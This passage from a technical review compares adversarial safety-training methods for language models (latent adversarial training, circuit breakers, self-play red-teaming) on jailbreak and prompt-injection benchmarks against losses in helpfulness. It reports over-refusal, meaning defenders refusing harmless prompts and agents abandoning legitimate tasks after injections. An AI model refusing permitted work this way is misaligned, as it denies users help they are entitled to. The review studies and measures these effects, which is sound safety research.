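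XSTest's prompts are short and plainly worded. Paulus and colleagues, who developed AdvGame, say XSTest tests lexical over-refusal, where alarming words set off a refusal. The disguised harmless requests in WildJailbreak test structural over-refusal, where a harmless prompt is built like a jailbreak. Results on the two can move in opposite directions, so XSTest alone can miss a loss of helpfulness. After AdvGame training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 88.0% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 84.4%, but only 69.9% of WildJailbreak's disguised ones, down from 98.8%.

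Measured helpfulness also depends on how answers are scored. A version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusal behaviour removed answered 98.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts when Liu and colleagues tested it, but only 84.8% when Paulus and colleagues did. That model hardly ever refuses, so the second group's judge probably marked down some answers for other reasons. Comparing a defender with its own starting model under the same judge is safer than comparing percentages from different papers.

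### Conversation and general ability

AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench can show whether answers in ordinary conversation have become clumsy or unhelpful. The language models that judge these tests tend to give longer answers higher scores, so AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length.

MMLU, the most common test of general ability, is a poor detector of damage from safety training. It asks multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and testers usually score it by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the four answer letters, so the model never has to write a reply. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B by self-play without any ordinary data, its MMLU score went from 68.0% to 68.1%, but its score on IFEval, which tests instruction-following, fell from 77.3% to 54.7%.

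Paulus and colleagues found an even larger gap in a defender that other researchers had trained with latent adversarial training, a method described below. It scored 67.2% on MMLU, close to the 69.3% of a Llama model without that training, but only 15.4% on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems on which the Llama model scored 71.7%. They don't explain the drop, which may come from the format of the replies as much as from lost reasoning ability. A user would notice either problem.

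### Agents that abandon their task

An agent can have a low attack success rate (ASR) and still fail its users. Suppose it completes 85 of 100 tasks when nobody attacks it. When every task includes an injected instruction, it obeys two of the injections and completes 60 tasks. Its ASR is only 2%, but it completes 25 fewer tasks. AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools, therefore counts completed tasks both with and without injections.

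Legitimate instructions inside documents need their own test, because injections appear there too. For example, a user may ask the agent to work through the steps in an attached checklist. An agent that has learned to ignore every instruction in a document will fail this user but score well on a benchmark in which all such instructions are malicious.

Developers sometimes measure an agent's helpfulness only on tasks without attacks, which is a weaker test than measuring it on tasks with them. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) gave an agent 100 requests for harmful actions. Their defence cut compliance by more than 80%, even when they forced the agent to begin with a tool call, and the agent kept its score on a standard test of tool use. But the harmful requests came from the user, and the standard test contains no attacks, so the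 experiment doesn't show whether the agent would finish a legitimate task after reading an injection.

### Two methods that work on the model's internals

The Self-RedTeam paper compares its method with two defences that don't generate attack prompts. Both change the model's activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output.

The first is latent adversarial training (LAT). Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, argue that ordinary fine-tuning mostly suppresses harmful abilities without removing them, so they attack the model at a deeper level. For a harmful request $x$ with a harmful reply $r$ and a refusal $c$, the attacker searches for a change $\delta$ to the activations that solves

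$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\; -\log P_\theta(r\mid x,\delta)-\log\big(1-P_\theta(c\mid x,\delta)\big)$$

The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the change small. The defender then trains with that change in place, on the loss

$$-\log P_\theta(c\mid x,\delta)-\log\big(1-P_\theta(r\mid x,\delta)\big)+L_{\text{ordinary}}$$

where $L_{\text{ordinary}}$ preserves its behaviour on ordinary conversations. This is Mądry and colleagues' min–max scheme with activations in place of pixels. It is also cheap. On Llama 2, it used about 36 times fewer GPU-hours than R2D2, which has to search for strings of text.

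The second method, circuit breakers, has no attacker. Zou and colleagues collect harmful replies, and train the model so that its activations on them point in a direction unrelated to the original model's. The loss at step $t$ of $T$ is

$$\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)\max\big(0,\cos(h_0(x_s),h(x_s))\big)+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\big\|h_0(x_r)-h(x_r)\big\|_2$$

Here $h_0$ and $h$ are the activations of the original and the new model, $x_s$ is harmful text, and $x_r$ is text on which the model should stay the same. The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The second term has no weight at first, and by the end the two terms have equal weight. If the training works, a model that has started to write something harmful can't continue it coherently.

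The table shows tests of these methods by two other groups. The second set of tests includes the defender from Wang and colleagues' two-round loop.

| Tested by | Defender | ASR, disguised harmful requests | XSTest harmless requests answered | Disguised harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 67.5% | 92.4% | 98.4% | 24.7% |
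| | with LAT | 13.8% | 0.4% | 82.4% | 9.7% |
| | with circuit breakers | 31.2% | 93.6% | 89.2% | 25.7% |
| | with Self-RedTeam | 19.2% | 94.8% | 90.8% | 22.0% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 86.4% | 94.8% | 99.2% | 35.0% |
| | with LAT | 22.8% | 55.2% | 88.4% | 32.2% |
| | with circuit breakers | 86.5% | 95.2% | 99.6% | 35.5% |
| | with Self-RedTeam | 48.4% | 96.4% | 97.6% | 35.8% |
| Paulus and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 58.6% | 84.4% | 98.8% | 29.9% |
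| | Llama 3 8B with LAT | 5.8% | 62.0% | 68.0% | 25.5% |
| | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 6.9% | 82.4% | 48.4% | 28.2% |
| | Llama 3 8B, Wang and colleagues | 0.1% | 59.2% | 11.2% | 9.4% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B with AdvGame | 6.4% | 88.0% | 69.9% | 32.8% |

#### Why the LAT results differ so much

In Liu and colleagues' test, LAT cut the rate of harmful answers to almost zero on several benchmarks, including 1.0% on DAN, but the Llama model answered only one of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported almost no loss of helpfulness. After LAT, their Llama 3 8B answered 99.8% of harmless requests, down from 100%, and its MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. GCG's success rate fell from 19.7% to 0.9%.

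Part of the difference comes from the test. Sheshadri and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write harmless requests in the style of their harmful ones, and counted refusals by searching the replies for stock phrases. The original model refused none of these requests, so they were probably easier than XSTest's. The phrase search would also miss evasive replies that used other wording.

The LAT models tested also differed. When Paulus and colleagues tested the version of Llama 3 that Sheshadri and colleagues had released, it answered 62.0% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which is a serious loss but much smaller than the fall to 0.4%. Liu and colleagues used Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, which Sheshadri and colleagues had not trained, and they say that LAT is sensitive to details such as which layers it changes. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the limit $\epsilon$ by trying several values. A limit that suits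 one model may be too loose for another and teach it to refuse anything that sounds dangerous. The 0.4% is therefore better evidence that LAT is hard to transfer than that it always does this much damage, and the 62.0% is the fairer figure for the method.

#### Why circuit breakers failed on Qwen

Zou and colleagues reported that circuit breakers cut the average ASR over ten kinds of test from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B, and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B. Liu and colleagues found that they had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-7B. The ASR on WildGuard's disguised harmful prompts was 29.7%, against 30.3% for the original model, and every other score was also about the same. A defence that generalised badly would probably still have changed some scores, so the training seems hardly to have altered the model, perhaps because the layers and settings came from work on other models. In that case,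 Qwen's preserved helpfulness is not evidence that circuit breakers can reduce ASR without making a model less helpful.

XSTest is not a held-out test of helpfulness for Zou and colleagues' Llama defender, because they included it in the data on which the model had to stay the same. In Paulus and colleagues' test, the defender answered 82.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts but only 48.4% of the disguised harmless prompts, as we would expect if it had learned to handle XSTest in particular.

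Zou and colleagues also measured refusals on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, where circuit breakers raised Llama's refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2%. They compared circuit breakers with a small classifier that reads the model's activations and stops harmful replies, adjusting the classifier until it blocked about as many WildChat requests as circuit breakers did. The best classifier let through 6.8% of attacks and circuit breakers 3.1%, although the attackers didn't know about the classifier and so couldn't try to evade it. Few other comparisons hold over-refusal constant, and without this a lower ASR may only mean that the model refuses more requests overall.

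### Whether robustness must cost usefulness

The belief that a robust model must be a less useful one comes from image classification. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a simple problem where the trade-off is provable. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the correct label with probability $p$, and a great many weak features, each only slightly related to the label. Averaging the weak features gives almost perfect accuracy. But an attacker who may change every feature a little can make all the weak ones look as if they came from the opposite class, while the strong one stays as it was. They prove that

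$$\text{accuracy under attack}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

for any classifier whose ordinary accuracy is at least $1-\delta$. With $p=0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack. One that uses only the strong feature scores 95% on both.

Suppose an input's strong feature suggests a dog and its weak features suggest a cat. In ordinary data, such an input is nearly always a cat with a misleading strong feature. Under attack, it is usually a dog whose weak features someone has altered, so the same input calls for a different answer and no rule can get both cases right.

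A company trainer and a con artist might ask a chatbot for a sample phishing email in identical words, and La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues proved that a similar problem arises when a harmful plan is spread over several innocent questions. In these cases, a defender must either refuse the legitimate user or help the malicious one. But the question about a frozen process is harmless whoever asks it, as are most of the XSTest prompts that resemble harmful requests, so better training could in principle stop models from refusing them.

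Published losses of helpfulness vary widely and depend a lot on how the training is done. AdvGame cut the attack success rate on disguised harmful requests by more than 50 points on both of its models, but compliance with disguised harmless requests fell about five times as far on Llama 3.1 8B as on Qwen2.5-7B. Paulus and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacker. Qwen was the stronger model, so its attacker could write harmless prompts that the defender wrongly refused, and the defender learned to answer them. They didn't test this explanation directly, but Self-RedTeam shows the same gap between the two models in their tests.

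The evidence for the opposite claim, that robustness barely reduces helpfulness, is also weak. Zou and colleagues call the trade-off "widely accepted" but report that their own method loses less than 1% on capability tests. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6's abilities did not decline. Wang and colleagues' average score on general ability held steady through both rounds of their loop, but the defender they released answered only about one in nine disguised harmless requests, a failure that none of the general ability scores would have shown.

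Comparisons can also exaggerate the loss of helpfulness. Zou and colleagues list an MT-Bench score of 6.00 for R2D2 and 7.60 for an ordinary Mistral chat model. But apart from adversarial training, R2D2 had received only supervised fine-tuning, which accounts for some of the gap. Sheshadri and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by starting every method from Llama 2 7B Chat. On a version of MT-Bench scored from 0 to 1, the model's score fell from 0.633 to 0.569 with R2D2 and to 0.586 with LAT.

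### What limits the loss

#### Harmless look-alikes in the training data

The evidence is strongest for adding harmless prompts that look like attacks to the training data. In WildTeaming's experiment, this almost eliminated refusals of harmless requests written like jailbreaks and barely raised the attack success rate. The added prompts have to resemble the ones users will send. LAT's ordinary data came from general conversations, and the defender did worse on both kinds of harmless look-alike. The circuit-breaker model was trained on XSTest and did well on it. Paulus and colleagues suggest adding a varied set of harmless prompts built like jailbreaks when the attacker is too weak to invent them. They left these out of AdvGame to study the game between the two models alone.

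#### A reward for finishing the original task

An agent rewarded only for ignoring injections earns as much by stopping work at the first suspicious email as by finishing the email summary the user asked for. Adding an equal reward for completing the user's task makes finishing earn twice as much as stopping. OpenAI rewards its defenders for both, and Self-RedTeam does something similar for chatbots by penalising refusals of harmless prompts. The reasoning is sound, but there is little direct evidence for it. The ablations of Self-RedTeam and AdvGame keep this kind of reward in every version, so they don't measure how much it contributes.

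#### Ordinary data

Mixing in ordinary conversations restores conversational quality but makes the model less safe. On Qwen2.5-7B, adding Liu and colleagues' supervised loss on harmless prompts raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 20.7% to 34.9%, slightly above the 33.4% before training. But the attack success rate rose from 31.8% to 48.9% on disguised harmful requests and from 5.8% to 22.2% on DAN. The extra data presumably pulled the model back towards its original behaviour, including complying with harmful requests. IFEval recovered only a little, from 65.8% to 68.4%, compared with 74.3% before training.

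As with conversational quality, the hidden reasoning seems to cause most of that remaining loss, since the version without it scored 72.6% on IFEval with no ordinary data. Developers who see a drop on a test like this should check whether the new reply format caused it before they blame the attacks.

#### A penalty for drifting from the starting model

The penalty compares the new model with a frozen copy of the original on ordinary prompts. For each next token $y$, it adds

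$$\sum_y P_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{P_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

to the loss. This quantity, the KL divergence, is zero when the two models agree. If the original gave two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the new model gives them 0.5 each, it is about 0.37. Supervised training on ordinary data instead pushes the model towards whatever replies the dataset contains, even where the model would have written something better. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the penalty generally worked better, and suspected that it helps most when the dataset is poor relative to the model. Their main results don't isolate the effect, because they used supervised data with Llama 2 and the penalty with Llama 3.

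The penalty protects only the kinds of prompts developers apply it to. Sheshadri and colleagues applied it to ordinary conversations, and the Llama 3 model they trained still refused many of XSTest's harmless prompts. Circuit breakers include a similar term for activations. When Zou and colleagues left refusals out of the text this term protects, the model became more robust but lost capability.

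### Counting the harm on both sides

Percentages on benchmarks hide how often each kind of request arrives. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are attacks and 20,000 are harmless look-alikes. Training that cuts the ASR from 30% to 10% stops 200 harmful answers a day. If it also makes the model refuse one more look-alike in every hundred, it adds 200 wrongful refusals. Let $h$ be the cost of one harmful answer and $w$ the cost of one wrongful refusal. The training is worthwhile if

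$$\frac{h}{w}>\frac{20{,}000\times\text{rise in over-refusal}}{1{,}000\times\text{fall in ASR}}$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 1, so the training is worthwhile as long as a harmful answer is worse than a wrongful refusal. With five extra percentage points of over-refusal, a harmful answer would have to be more than five times as bad as a wrongful refusal. The table applies the same calculation to published results, assuming that the benchmark rates hold for this traffic.

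| Change | Harmful answers stopped per day | Extra wrongful refusals per day | A harmful answer must be this many times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildTeaming, all four kinds of safety data, compared with none | 693 | 160 | 0.2 |
| AdvGame on Qwen2.5-7B | 611 | 1,120 | 1.8 |
| AdvGame on Llama 3.1 8B | 522 | 5,780 | 11 |
| WildTeaming, harmful requests only, compared with all four kinds | 15 | 10,560 | 704 |

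Harmless requests that resemble attacks are mostly easier to recognize in real use than in the benchmark, so the model would probably refuse fewer of them. The last row still shows that removing the final points of attack success rate (ASR) can add many refusals of harmless requests.

Whether 11 wrongful refusals are acceptable to prevent one harmful answer depends on the harm. They are hard to justify if the answer is an insulting tweet, but even 704 may be justified if it is usable help with a weapon. Wrongful refusals also vary, since someone who can't get a joke explained loses less than someone urgently asking which medicines are dangerous together. A single threshold for every subject will be too strict for some and too lax for others, so developers do better to set a separate threshold for each kind of harm.

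If the 1,000 attacks come from 200 people who each try five times, and the attempts are independent, the share of people who succeed at least once falls from 83% to 41%. That is about 84 fewer successful attackers, compared with 200 fewer successful attacks. Legitimate users can also rephrase their requests, so some wrongful refusals delay them by only a minute.

Added refusals among the other 979,000 requests can outweigh everything else. Zou and colleagues' circuit breakers raised refusals on WildChat by four percentage points. The same increase across all the ordinary traffic would add about 39,000 refusals a day, while the fall in average ASR from 38.1% to 3.8% would stop 343 harmful answers. For the change to be worthwhile, each harmful answer would have to be at least 114 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, even before counting any of the look-alikes.
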